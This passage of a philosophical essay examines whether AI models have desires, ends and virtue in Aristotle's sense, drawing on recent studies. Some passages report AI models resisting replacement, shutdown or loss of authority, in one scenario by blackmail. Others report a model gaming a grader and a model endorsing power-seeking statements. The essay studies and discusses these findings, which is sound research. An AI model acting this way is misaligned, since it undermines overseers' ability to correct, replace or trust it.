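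Any desire the model has in these tests would therefore have to be for something like avoiding replacement or passing the programming test. To find it, researchers could look for a pattern that makes the model rank one outcome highly and, when strengthened, makes it work harder for that outcome alone. The probe for task preferences predicts rankings, which shows that a ranking can have a counterpart inside the network, but it doesn't show that this counterpart moves the model to do anything.

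### Ranking an outcome and pursuing it

Aristotle compares asserting with pursuing. A model that picks "1,000 people saved" over "one person saved" has done something like assert that saving more people is better. In the writing competition, it could also have pursued that outcome by writing a better essay, but it did not.

Someone might defend the model by pointing out that good professionals don't let their preferences affect their work. A translator may take the same care over a letter for a client she dislikes as over one for a friend. She still has preferences, but her wish to do her job well determines how she translates. Perhaps a model's training gives it something like this wish, so its other desires don't affect what it does.

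But the effort instruction shows that the models were not doing their best. If the translator knew she could save a thousand people by taking more care than usual, we would expect her to do so. If she said that saving them mattered more to her than saving one person, but then translated exactly as before, we would doubt that she wanted to save them.

In the competition, the prompt gave the model an easy way to help, so a wish to save the thousand people should have had some effect, unless the model represented the offer as false. This makes it harder to defend the models by saying that their rankings express idle wishes, like the wish never to die.

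On the best reading of these results, paired choices measure something closer to judgment than to desire. Something may still move these models to act, since the o3 snapshots that Højmark and colleagues tested changed their behaviour to suit the grader. What a model pursues may come from the behaviour that training rewarded and have little to do with the outcomes it picks when asked.

### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

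Cappelen and Dever (2025) think language models have beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein summarize their argument as an inference from the models' ability to answer questions and make suggestions. The argument starts from what models plainly do and doesn't need a theory of what a belief or desire is.

Aristotle's contrast makes the argument less convincing for desires than for beliefs. Answering a question or suggesting that someone take the earlier train normally involves asserting something. A person who makes that suggestion usually also wants to help, but whether a model wants anything is the point in dispute.

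Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models meet the conditions set by existing theories of the mind. They find strong evidence that models represent the world. For example, one network was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, yet researchers could read the state of each square from its internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. But a system could represent the world this well without having any desires.

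Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that models have them inconclusive. They consider models' behaviour in games suggestive, but point out that a pure language model only produces text, which gives it few ways to carry out a complex plan. This limitation applies less to AI agents, which have tools.

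Stalnaker's definition also shows why the writing competition is hard to interpret. A model that desired to save a thousand people, and believed that winning would save them, would be disposed to write a better essay. Since the models didn't write better essays, they lacked the desire, the belief, or both. An experiment with a more believable offer would help separate these possibilities. For example, a user could mention in passing what depends on the work, and researchers could check whether the quality of the work changed with how highly the model ranked that outcome.

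Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that any attribution of states such as preferences to a model must rest on the model's behaviour. On this principle, a pattern inside a network that resembles a preference would show that the model had one only if the pattern also made the right difference to what the model does. The principle doesn't specify which behaviour matters, and picking an outcome in a test is behaviour too. For Aristotle, the behaviour would have to include pursuit or avoidance, so a model that desired an outcome would have to be disposed to do something for its sake, beyond picking it from a list.

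## Whether desire needs a living, perceiving body

Many philosophers in Aristotle's tradition would deny that a future model wanted to save anyone, even if it wrote better essays whenever a thousand lives depended on their quality, because it is not alive and cannot feel pleasure or pain. Aristotle himself linked desire to animals partly because of his account of perception and partly because of his account of how desire moves a body.

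### From touch to desire

In *On the Soul* (414b1–6), Aristotle argues that every animal has desire, because every animal has touch, and whatever has a sense finds some things pleasant and wants them. He starts from touch because animals use it to detect food. He describes hunger as an appetite for what is dry and hot and thirst as an appetite for what is wet and cold, all qualities that touch detects.

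The argument shows that whatever perceives also desires, but not that whatever desires must perceive. To rule out desire in things that can't perceive, Aristotle needs a closer link between desire and pleasure, and he offers one in Book 3, chapter 7. He writes there that to feel pleasure or pain is to be active with the perceptive "mean" toward what is good or bad as such. The mean is a balanced condition of the sense organ, which lets a hand at a middling temperature notice both hot and cold. He adds that actual pursuit and avoidance are the same thing as this activity. So when a dog smells its dinner, feeling pleasure and starting to want the food are a single step.

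The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025) explains this biologically. Animals feel pleasure when they perceive what suits their nature and helps keep them alive, and pain when they perceive what harms them. On this reading, pleasure and pain are both necessary and sufficient for basic desires. A being that nothing could benefit or harm would have no such desires. What an animal enjoys isn't always good for it, since a rat may enjoy poisoned bait, but Aristotle allows that things that merely seem good can also move an animal.

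Perceiving also takes more than being affected. Plants grow warm in the sun, but Aristotle denies that they perceive warmth, because they have no mean and simply become warm (424a32–b3). A thermometer seems to be in the same position. So adding a temperature sensor to a language model would not be enough to give it an appetite for warmth. Something in the system would also have to make warmth pleasant or unpleasant to it.

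### Puppets, heat and breath

Aristotle explains how desire moves an animal's limbs by comparing the animal to an automatic puppet (701b1–16). A tiny movement sets the puppet going by releasing levers, which knock its twisted strings against one another. An animal's bones are like the levers, and its tendons are like the strings. He also mentions a toy wagon that goes round in a circle when the child riding it pushes straight ahead, because its wheels are of different sizes.

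According to *On the Motion of Animals*, animals differ from both toys because their parts change in quality. The same part can grow as it warms and shrink as it cools. Perceptions, images and thoughts cause these changes, which is why people shudder at the thought of something frightening. A slight change near the heart can turn the whole face red, much as a small movement of the rudder causes a large movement of the ship's bow.

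The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the sequence as follows.

1. The animal perceives, imagines or thinks of something pleasant or painful.
2. Its body warms if the thing is pleasant and chills if it is painful.
3. The change in temperature makes the *connate breath* (*pneuma*), an air-like substance around the heart, expand or contract.
4. This produces the force that works the tendons. Meanwhile the warmth or chill prepares the flesh around the joints for movement.
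5. The animal moves.

The warming is only the bodily side of desire, which also involves perceiving the object, so warming your chest at a stove isn't enough to make you want something. A perception or thought can also cause a movement that doesn't come from desire. A pounding heart and an erection, which Aristotle discusses in chapter 11, can both occur when the person would rather they didn't.

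Physiologists no longer believe in connate breath. Animals have desires, but they move by nerve signals and muscle contractions, so desire can't depend on the mechanism Aristotle describes. Changing in quality isn't enough for desire. Many car engines have a thermostat containing wax, which expands as the coolant heats up and opens a valve. The wax changes in quality, as no part of the wooden puppet could, but nobody thinks it has desires. The part of Aristotle's contrast that remains is that an animal's movement begins with something it finds pleasant or painful.

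### Things with their own source of change

Aristotle has a more general reason for separating animals from machines. In *Physics* 2.1, he says that natural things, such as animals, plants, earth and fire, have a source of change and rest in themselves. A bed has no such source insofar as it is a bed. If someone drops it, it falls because it is made of wood, which is heavy. Aristotle borrows an example from the sophist Antiphon, who said that if someone buried a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not another bed.

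This passage doesn't mention desire, and an inner source of change is not enough for desire, since fire has one but desires nothing. Aristotle connects the two in *On the Soul*, where he imagines that an axe is a natural body (412b11–17). Its soul would then be whatever makes it an axe. But a real axe has no soul, because only a natural body with its own source of movement and rest can have one. Since desire is a power of the soul, an axe has no desires.

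Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, applies a similar argument to AI. He works in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who adopted much of Aristotle's philosophy. He regards an AI system as an artefact, a sophisticated collection of parts whose goals come from its engineers. Even if new goal-directed behaviour emerged, he would trace it back to those goals. He uses the term *teleonomy* for this kind of goal-directedness, which results from running a program, and contrasts it with the goals that natural things have in themselves.

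The term doesn't separate machines from animals as clearly as he needs. Tabaczek explains that the biologist Ernst Mayr favoured it in discussions of evolution, and quotes Mayr's view that an organism's behaviour, so far as it rests on its genetic code, is no more or less purposive than a suitably programmed computer's.

Being made by somebody doesn't settle the question by itself. A doctor can restore a patient's health by craft, and the patient's body then keeps itself healthy. If a chemist assembled a working acorn from bottled chemicals, an oak would grow from it unaided. Current AI systems, unlike the oak, need people to replace their chips and supply their electricity, and a language model produces nothing until a person or a program sends it an input. The argument from artefacts is therefore strongest when it rests on what these systems fail to do for themselves, which could change.

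### Wish without appetite

Language models might seem better candidates for wish than for appetite, because wish requires judging that something is good but doesn't require hunger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Psychology* points out that Aristotle also doubts that intellect depends on the body in the way anger and joy do. So a being that could reason but had no appetites might still wish for things.

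Aristotle may have thought that the heavens have desires without ever being hungry or thirsty. In *On the Motion of Animals* he compares the way an eternal, unmoved mover moves the heavens with the way something good moves any living creature. In *Metaphysics* Book 12, he says that this mover causes motion as a loved thing does. Many commentators think he meant that the heavens really desire it.

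But this doesn't help the case for machine desire much, because the heavens would still be alive. Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus concluded that if they desire what is best, they must have souls. Aristotle says that perishable beings that can reason also have all the other powers of soul (415a8–10). This was true of every reasoning creature he knew, but he doesn't show that it had to be true. If he had encountered a computer that seemed to reason, he would have had to give up the generalization or deny that the computer was reasoning.

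In the *Politics*, Aristotle says that children have spirit, wish and appetite from birth, while reasoning develops later (1334b22–25). This makes wish look less independent of the other desires, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that wish is always a product of reason. Perhaps a child begins with a general wanting and gradually learns through reasoning what is worth wanting. If so, a mind that had never wanted anything would have no desire for reasoning to shape.

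Aristotle's physiology is less of an obstacle. When a woman gets up early to exercise because she wishes to be healthy, on his account her wish moves her legs through the same kind of bodily change as thirst would. In an AI agent, a program that carries out commands could take the place of that bodily change. It is harder to say how anything could matter to the agent if nothing had ever been pleasant or painful to it.

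### Whether other materials would do

Twentieth-century philosophers argued over whether Aristotle's theory allows for minds made of other materials. In *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975), Hilary Putnam credited Aristotle with seeing that psychology depends on form rather than matter. Putnam wrote that we could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter. He and Martha Nussbaum defended a more careful version of this reading in *Changing Aristotle's Mind* (1992).

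Their reading has some support in the texts. Aristotle calls the soul the form of a living body, and the same form can sometimes exist in different materials, as a sphere can be bronze or wooden. He also thinks that animals without blood have something corresponding to it that serves the same function.

Myles Burnyeat rejected the reading in *Is an Aristotelian Philosophy of Mind Still Credible?*, which circulated as a draft for years before its publication in 1992. For Aristotle, bronze can exist without being a sphere, but a dead eye is an eye only in name. An animal's matter is therefore already alive, and there is no neutral material for an engineer to replace. Burnyeat also argued that, for Aristotle, the only change in an eye when it sees red is that it becomes aware of red, with no further physical process that makes up the seeing. He concluded that we should abandon Aristotle's philosophy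 of mind altogether, since we no longer think of matter as inherently capable of awareness.

Nussbaum and Putnam replied that *On the Motion of Animals* describes many physical changes. Their reply is more convincing for desire than for perception. Whatever Aristotle thinks happens in an eye that sees red, he plainly thinks that an animal's body warms or cools when it wants something. Desire therefore involves a bodily process that another material might be able to carry out.

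However, Aristotle warns against taking the comparison with spheres and circles too far. In *Metaphysics* Book 7, chapter 11, he criticizes Socrates the Younger, a contemporary, for suggesting that a human being could exist without the usual bodily parts as a circle can exist without bronze. He replies that an animal is a perceiving thing, and that its definition must mention movement and therefore parts in the right condition. Perhaps those parts could be made of something else, but they would have to be able to do what an animal's parts do.

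Even if Nussbaum and Putnam's reading is right, it doesn't show that running the right program is enough for desire. By 1992 Putnam had abandoned his earlier view that mental states are computational states. On their reading, a creature made of unfamiliar materials might feel hunger, but it wouldn't follow that a data centre could.

### No feelings, no virtue

The best-known arguments against AI in this tradition are about virtue. In 2022 Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp argued that a robot can *behave* virtuously but cannot, at least for now, *be* virtuous. They hold that virtue requires the right feelings, and that AI obviously has none. Setting feelings aside, they argue that AI also lacks the firm character, right reasons and practical wisdom that virtue needs. They leave open whether AI could be different in the distant future.

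Showing that a machine has no virtue would not show that it has no desire, since a thief has little virtue but a strong desire for money. The premise that AI systems feel neither pleasure nor pain is more important here, because if it is true, they have no appetite on Aristotle's account. But Constantinescu and Crisp assert this premise without arguing for it.

In *Clockwork Courage*, Okamoto (2023) replies to critics of robot virtue that robots can have "virtual virtues". These would serve the well-being of the people the robot affects, whereas human virtues serve the happiness of the person who has them. A robot that lifts patients safely might be excellent in this sense. Okamoto's account applies the word "virtue" to machines by dropping the idea that they have a good of their own, so it gives no reason to think that they want anything.

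Tabaczek allows that AI has appetites in a very wide sense. In the Thomistic tradition, an appetite can be any inclination toward what accords with a thing's nature, even one the thing knows nothing about, such as a stone's tendency to fall. An emotion, however, is a movement of the *sense* appetite, which he thinks belongs only to humans and higher animals. He denies AI a human will for a different reason, following Aquinas in grounding intellect and will in an immaterial soul that no arrangement of matter can produce. This would rule out a human will in a machine however lifelike its body was, but only readers who already believe in such a soul will be persuaded.

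In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) rely less on metaphysics. They say that language models lack our biological nature and have no life to live in a world they share with us, so they can at best simulate virtue. They quote an example from Nigel Shadbolt and Roger Hampson, in which a soldier who defuses a bomb has courage but a bomb-disposal robot does not, because the robot neither feels pain nor fears death. Ober and Tasioulas do not rule out future systems that could reason about practical matters as people do, but they doubt that such systems would have a human nature.

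The bomb example is persuasive because the soldier has something to lose. The explosion could destroy the robot too, but it seems that this wouldn't be bad *for the robot*. The reason needn't be that the robot is made of metal.

### Zare's three conditions

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) tries to specify what would give a machine something to lose. Zare accepts that language models have functional emotions, citing the emotion patterns Anthropic's researchers found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model could have learned the relations between fear, anger and joy from human writing without having an emotional life of its own. Zare adds three conditions for emotions to belong to an agent and form a character.

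- **Regulation of a body.** Some internal variable, such as battery charge, must affect whether the system can keep working. The system must monitor this variable and change its behaviour in response.
- **Continuity over time.** What happens to the system must change how it later evaluates things and what it expects. A log that it can search is not enough.
- **An integrated self-model.** The system must be organized so that certain states, commitments and past events count as its own, and this must survive a change of prompt.

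Living tissue is not one of these conditions. Zare thinks that some simple robots, built to keep their internal states within limits, already have "grounded affect", though they have no history. Zare means that the robots' own states directly change what they do, and does not claim that they feel anything. A language model that only reads and writes text usually fails the first condition. It can describe a shutdown as bad for a character in a story, but this doesn't make a shutdown bad for the model.

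Zare considers the objection that if the words "battery low" changed an agent's plans just as a falling charge does, it shouldn't matter that one is text and the other is a battery. Zare answers that an agent can ignore a sentence, and later text can contradict it, but a flat battery stops the agent regardless. Zare would accept that a text-based system met the condition if it had limits that were equally impossible to ignore.

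This is a sensible way to distinguish real limits from descriptions of limits, but it may not be enough to give a system stakes. A phone monitors its charge, dims its screen and stops background tasks as the battery runs down, and it shuts off if these measures fail. It would be odd to say that the phone wants to stay on. Zare could answer that the phone's responses are too simple and too few. Then the variety of the responses would matter as well as the battery, and we would need to know how much variety is enough.

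The second and third conditions are stricter than desire requires. Aristotle thinks that even animals whose only sense is touch have pleasure, pain and appetite (433b31–434a5). A grub that pulls away from a flame doesn't need memories of earlier flames. Continuity matters more for decision, which can last for months, and for the settled character that Zare's paper is really about. Zare also concedes that the necessity of the three conditions is "argued rather than demonstrated".

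### What each side has to show

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. An artificial heart made of plastic and metal can do a heart's job because the job is to pump blood. Likewise, if some state of a machine settles its choices, starts its actions and presents something as good, a functionalist would call that state a desire. Anyone who thinks desire also requires life needs a separate argument for that. The history of physiology favours the functionalist, since biologists stopped explaining animal movement by connate breath and started explaining it by nerves and muscles, without concluding that animals have no desires.

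John Searle, a critic of functionalism, pointed out that nobody could digest a pizza by running a computer simulation of digestion. But a program that simulates addition really does add. The dispute is partly about whether desire is more like digestion or addition. Starting an action looks more like addition, because an AI agent that runs a delete command actually deletes the file. Pleasure and pain look more like digestion if they depend on a body being helped or harmed, because describing a burn doesn't injure anyone.

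Those who think desire needs a living body have to say which feature of life matters. Keeping oneself alive can't be enough, because plants do it and Aristotle denies them desire. It also has no obvious connection to many human desires, such as wanting a friend to win a chess match. An account based on survival has to explain how such desires could develop from hunger and thirst.

*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk building on late work by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, proposes instead that real desires must consist of simpler desires in a system's parts. A typical corporation goes on seeking profit when it replaces an employee, but a volunteer club's aims shift as members come and go, because the members' own motives make up those aims. On this view, a mind that really cares would be more like the club. Living things may be the only systems built this way so far, but the requirement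 is functional, so a machine could in principle meet it. We would still need evidence that any part of a neural network cares about anything, even in the simplest way.

Functionalists have to explain why the phone and the wax thermostat don't have desires, and they have to find something in a machine that plays the role of pleasure and pain. The emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a possible starting point, but they also appear when the model writes about other people's feelings.

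Zare suggests an experiment that wouldn't require a robot. Researchers could give an AI agent a real limit, such as a fixed number of tool calls, and compare the effect with that of merely telling an agent that it is nearing one. An agent that changed its plans only when its input mentioned the limit would be responding to a description. An agent that also changed them as the real limit approached, without any mention of it in the input, would be tracking its own condition.

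A fuel gauge also tracks a car's condition, so researchers would need evidence of more than tracking to find anything like pain. A child who has burned her hand on a stove avoids stoves afterwards, even kinds she has never seen, and will give up a treat rather than touch one. Researchers could test whether running out of resources had similarly wide effects on an agent. If it did, a functionalist would have good reason to say the agent disliked running out. Someone who thinks pain requires a living body would have to explain what the agent still lacked.

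## Whether an end given by others can be the agent's own

Even if an AI agent had a state that settled its choices, moved it to act and presented something as good, the end it pursued might still belong to the company that trained it or the person who typed the request. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, argue that a machine can work out the means to a goal, but people fix the goal when they write its algorithm. They conclude that machines are instruments of their designers, users and owners, who deserve the praise or blame for what the machines do.

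People also get their ends from others. A girl whose parents take her to help at a food bank every Saturday may grow up wanting to feed people, though she chose neither her parents nor the food bank. Aristotle says that the habits we form in childhood make "all the difference" (1103b25). If an end that came from others could not be one's own, hardly any adult would have an end of her own. So anyone who argues that a machine's ends are not its own because others gave them has to say what the girl has that the machine lacks.

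### Responsibility for how the good appears

In Book 3, chapter 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1114a31–b25), Aristotle answers an opponent who denies that bad people are to blame for their ends.

1. Everyone pursues what appears good to them.
2. Nobody controls this appearance, because the end appears to each person according to the kind of person they are.
3. So bad people do wrong out of ignorance of the true end, thinking that they will get what is best.
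4. Seeing the good correctly is therefore like having good eyesight, which is a gift of birth.

Aristotle replies that if people are somehow responsible for their characters, they are also somehow responsible for how the good appears to them. He has just argued that they are responsible for their characters, since people become unjust by cheating and self-indulgent by spending their time drinking. They may be unable to change now, but becoming that way was up to them, just as throwing a stone is up to a man even though he can't get it back once he has thrown it.

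Aristotle adds that even if nature fixed each person's end, good and bad people alike would still do everything else voluntarily for the sake of that end. Virtue and vice would therefore be equally voluntary, so his opponent can't claim credit for virtue while denying responsibility for vice.

Aristotle claims only that we are somehow "joint causes" of our states of character (1114b22–23), so parents, teachers and laws can be causes too. A joint cause has to contribute at some point, but not from the start. If responsibility for character required earlier responsibility all the way back, nobody would have it, because a four-year-old who shares his toys when his mother insists doesn't yet have a character that he helped to make.

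A network in reinforcement learning also contributes to what it becomes, because training strengthens or weakens its tendencies according to its outputs. But Aristotle is thinking of people who act voluntarily, from desires they already have. The four-year-old wants the toy and his mother's approval before he learns to share. Nobody has shown that a network wants anything early in training, so its first outputs may shape it without being voluntary acts. If it acquired a desire later, what it did from then on could count as its own contribution. The chapter therefore gives no reason to disqualify an end just because training produced it.

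### Virtue, practical wisdom and cleverness

In Book 6, chapter 12, Aristotle writes that virtue makes the goal right and practical wisdom makes right what leads to it (1144a7–9). Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is the intellectual virtue of deliberating well about how to live.

He also points out that people who do what the law requires unwillingly, in ignorance or for some ulterior reason are not themselves just, even though they do just things. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because inspectors visit does the same thing as an honest one. Good people act on decision and for the sake of the acts themselves.

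Cleverness is skill at finding the means to a goal. Aristotle praises it when the goal is fine and calls it villainy when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good end. He thinks only a good person sees that end, because vice distorts how things appear (1144a26–36). A swindler who studies a widow's finances for months may reason about them as well as an honest adviser. In Book 7 Aristotle adds that a clever person can be *akratic*, acting against her own decision, while a practically wise person cannot (1152a6–14).

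AI agents seem clever in Aristotle's sense, as the General Problem Solver did. But the clever swindler has an end of his own, though not a good one, while the objection to machines is that they have no ends of their own.

### The instrument for action

Aristotle describes something closer to this in his defense of slavery in Book 1, chapter 4 of the *Politics*. He says a ship's pilot uses both a lifeless instrument, the rudder, and a living one, the lookout. He adds that if shuttles could weave by themselves, on command or by anticipating what was wanted, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters no slaves.

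He then distinguishes instruments for production, such as a shuttle, which yields cloth, from instruments for action, such as a bed or a coat, which yield nothing beyond their use. Since he holds that life consists of action, he classes the slave as an instrument for action, who belongs entirely to the master. Later in the *Politics* he says that slaves lack the power to deliberate (1260a12) and have no share in a life based on decision (1280a32–34).

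This is false of the people Greeks enslaved. Thucydides reports that more than twenty thousand slaves fled the Athenians during the Peloponnesian War. Aristotle himself recommends offering slaves their freedom as a reward (1330a32–33), which would be pointless if they wanted nothing for themselves.

The description may fit an AI agent better than it ever fitted a person. An agent can follow reasoning and anticipate what its user wants, but nobody has yet shown that it wants anything for itself. If an agent kept pursuing an end when doing so served no one's instructions, that would be evidence that the description does not fit it.

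### Ends imposed on an artefact

Like Tabaczek, Fourie regards AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside (*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, 2025). Fourie adds that different people can impose conflicting ends on the same system. A shop's chatbot, for example, may have to help customers and also sell them warranties they don't need.

Fourie also uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity to explain why an agent might seem to have ends that nobody gave it. If a saw is to cut wood, it must be made of something hard, such as iron. Similarly, if an agent is to finish a task that takes a month, it must keep running for a month. An agent might therefore resist being switched off without valuing its own existence, because it has to stay on to finish the task.

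However, a system can pursue something that is neither an imposed end nor a condition of one. The network that learned to run to the end of the level in CoinRun pursued something its designers never intended. Fourie allows for such cases by saying that training, user inputs and circumstances can combine by accident to produce goal-like behaviour. But then it is wrong to say that all of an AI's goals are its makers' or users' goals. It doesn't follow that this goal was the network's own, since a river reaches the sea even though doing so is neither the river's end nor anyone else's.

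Fourie's account explains where a system's ends come from, but a further argument is needed to show that the system could not make those ends its own. A doctor can make caring for a patient her own end even though the hospital assigned the patient to her.

### Random selection and commitment

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that this variation is not choice. On his account, moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action. Such an agent's states must mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own. He holds that language models meet neither condition, and that adding randomness makes a model's output less predictable but does not make the model its author.

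He is right about randomness. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates the point with a game in which a model is supposed to be thinking of a secret number. Experimenters can run the game without randomness until they ask for the number, and then allow it in the answer. If the answer differs between runs, the difference arose only when the software picked the words, so it can't show that the model had settled on different numbers earlier.

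Keshet goes further and denies that models evaluate alternatives or commit to an outcome, even when they reason in writing first. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) provides evidence that agents do settle on an action before the output. The study tracked which action an agent favoured at successive points in its reasoning, over 1,004 decisions. The favoured action changed six times on average, then typically stayed the same from around the middle of the reasoning onward. The share of sentences about reading the situation fell from 68% before that point to 29% after it, and words to do with checking became almost four times as common.

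This resembles Bobzien's account of decision, in which a judgment closes the options that deliberation had left open. But the researchers could identify the point of commitment only in retrospect, and settling on one option doesn't by itself show commitment, since a roulette ball also settles into one pocket. A commitment should withstand some pressure to change. Researchers could insert a weak argument for a different action after the agent had settled on one, and compare how easily it changed course with how easily it would have done so earlier.

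Keshet also says that developers don't use sampling in training. This is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, where the sampled outputs affect what the model later does. But this effect alone doesn't make the outputs the model's commitments.

He gives a better example of missing commitment, a model whose answers in one place state that people ought to keep their promises and elsewhere justify breaking them, and which cannot reconcile the two. If a user pastes both answers into one conversation, a current model will usually produce a reconciliation. But if the model has fixed parameters and no stored memory, that reconciliation has no effect on the next conversation, whereas a person committed to a view on promises would still hold it the next day.

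### When no option is preferred

A student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. He preferred neither option, but they weren't equally good to him either. If they had been, a slight improvement to one would have made him prefer it, but he would have remained torn even if he had learned he could be slightly more useful as a soldier. Philosophers call such options *incommensurable*.

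Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents designed to maximize a score can't recognize hard choices. Suppose an agent scores two holidays out of ten for low cost and for architecture. Lisbon gets 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, while Barcelona gets 5 for cost and 8 for architecture. If the agent weights the two criteria equally, each city averages 6.5. If Lisbon's cost score rises to 8.2, Lisbon wins with 6.6. This small improvement breaks the tie because the agent had treated the holidays as equal.

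Wang suggests giving the agent several slightly different weightings and treating a choice as hard when they favor different options. With 55% of the weight on cost, Lisbon scores 6.65 and Barcelona 6.35. With 45% on cost, Barcelona leads by the same margin, and it still leads after Lisbon's small improvement. The choice therefore stays hard, as it did for the student.

An agent that recognized a hard choice would still have to resolve it, which for Wang means coming to prefer one option through deliberation. Tossing a coin would leave the agent without a preference. A student who decided to join the army through deliberation would have remade himself. Wang argues that no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives in this way, because even systems that modify their own reward functions follow procedures that people designed for their own purposes.

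Wang takes this as a fact without trying to prove it. Wang also acknowledges that the argument about maximizing a score doesn't apply directly to language models, since they don't calculate a score for each real option as they write. Wang regards them as playing the role of someone making a choice. But the agents in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* moved from favouring one action to favouring another as they reasoned, so a language model's inclinations can change without a programmer changing its objective.

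But a change of inclination during one task isn't a change of ends. A student who had put his country before his mother would probably see later choices differently, whereas an agent with fixed parameters normally starts its next task as it started the last one. Notes from earlier tasks would matter only if they changed what it pursued.

Developers can also retrain a model whenever they like, while the girl's parents can't restore her wish to feed people if she loses it at eighteen. This difference in power doesn't settle whether the model's current end is its own, because a person whose ends a hypnotist could change still has her own ends until he changes them.

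Wang asks for more than Aristotle's definition of decision does. Whether or not people can deliberate about ends, a doctor can decide how to treat a patient without reconsidering her wish to heal. Similarly, an agent that could not change its objectives might still decide if it had a wish to start from.

### Weighing one value against another

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, grant for the sake of argument that a trained system could behave as well as a nice teenager. It would respond well in familiar situations, and they compare this to Aristotle's "natural virtue", the good tendencies someone may have without practical wisdom. Aristotle says that a person with only these tendencies is like a strong body that moves without sight and falls heavily (1144b10–12).

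They deny that such a system could be wise, because it couldn't weigh competing values in a non-arbitrary way. In one example, someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, but he has always longed to see the band Primus, and going to their concert would mean staying away overnight. Some people would forgive him for breaking the promise. A system trained both to keep promises and to recognize what matters in a person's life would need some way to tell which should take priority here. A third set of training examples might provide one, but then something would have to determine when to follow those examples.

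Groff and Symons support this with Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot that DeepMind trained to follow 19 rules. They report that it couldn't adjudicate between conflicting rules. Developers have since made weighing conflicting principles an explicit aim of training. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, a document of principles for the model, Anthropic asks for judgment and sensitivity in cases of moral uncertainty. Wang would answer that training still settles the trade-offs in advance.

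A similar regress would arise for people, since no human could weigh values wisely if every weighing had to follow from a further rule. Groff and Symons avoid this by treating practical wisdom as a power that no rule captures, and Aristotle likewise says that judgment in particular cases rests with perception (1109b23). But a neural network isn't a list of rules either. It may respond to the details of a case without applying a further rule, and if so, the regress doesn't arise.

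Experiments could help show whether the model's weighing is arbitrary. Researchers could vary the story so that a neighbour offers to water the geraniums, or so that the geraniums are all the colleague has left of his late mother's garden. If the weighing isn't arbitrary, the model's judgment should change with details like these but not with the order of the options. Cook and colleagues' results give some support to Groff and Symons, because one model's offers changed sharply depending on whether it was advising the player or playing the game itself. But this evidence comes from an older model in one game, and it can't rule out that a trained system could do better.

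Their argument is also about wisdom. A bad person may weigh his values terribly and still decide.

### Models trained on the *Nicomachean Ethics*

In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained models on two opposed constitutions. They based the "Virtuous" one on the first four books of the *Nicomachean Ethics* and the "Subordinate" one on Aristotle's account of slavery in the *Politics*. A third, "Generic" constitution called for helpful and harmless behaviour.

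Under Article III of the Virtuous constitution, "Deliberate Choice Rather Than Obedience", an assistant should judge each instruction for itself, complying when this is reasonable, refusing when compliance would be harmful, and redirecting the user when a better end is available. Article V of the Subordinate constitution requires the assistant to leave the final ends of action to humans.

The training had three steps.

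1. A model trained only to be helpful answered a prompt, such as a request for advice on stealing a wallet.
2. Another model criticized and rewrote the answer to fit one of the constitutions.
3. The researchers trained the first model on the original prompts paired with the rewritten answers, along with an equal number of ordinary helpful examples.

They did this with Mistral-7B, a small model, and repeated the main experiments with two larger ones, which produced their own rewritten answers.

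Both Aristotelian constitutions led to a refusal to help steal the wallet. Under the Virtuous version, the stated reason was the system's own commitment to honesty and integrity, while under the Subordinate version it was that the system is an instrument under human authority. The two cases resemble the honest shopkeeper and the one who fears inspectors, except that here we have only the stated reasons to tell them apart.

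The researchers then asked the models whether they would endorse 779 statements, for example about wanting more power or accepting limits on their development. They counted the answers that could be dangerous in a much more capable system. The Virtuous models gave the most such answers at every level of training, and the Subordinate models gave the fewest. But the Subordinate models behaved worse than the Virtuous ones when asked to help with harmful acts.

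Del Pinal and colleagues also tested behaviour. In 50 scenarios, a user pressed the model to give up something such as its authority to act without approval. In 240 others, the model read staff emails revealing, for instance, that the organization planned to replace it. Virtuous models resisted more than Subordinate ones in both tests.

The paper's title makes this sound more alarming than it is. In the email scenarios, a model counted as acting against the plan whether it blackmailed someone or merely asked for the plan to be reconsidered. A conscientious employee might make the same request. The researchers say their measure concerns autonomy and potential control over people, and doesn't show what ultimate goals such a system would have.

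### A settled disposition or a role

Aristotle says that a person acts virtuously only if they know what they are doing, decide on the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging state (1105a31–33).

The experiments provide some evidence of a stable disposition. The researchers changed the models' parameters, so the tendency to resist doesn't depend on a prompt that assigns a role. It also appeared in models trained only on ordinary safety requests that had nothing to do with replacement or oversight, such as the one about the wallet.

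In a companion experiment in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) narrowed the training further, giving each model safety examples about only harassment or only illegal acts. When asked about 360 ethical statements, these models still gave answers that largely matched the constitution behind their training. The virtue constitution is the least informative case, however, because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics.

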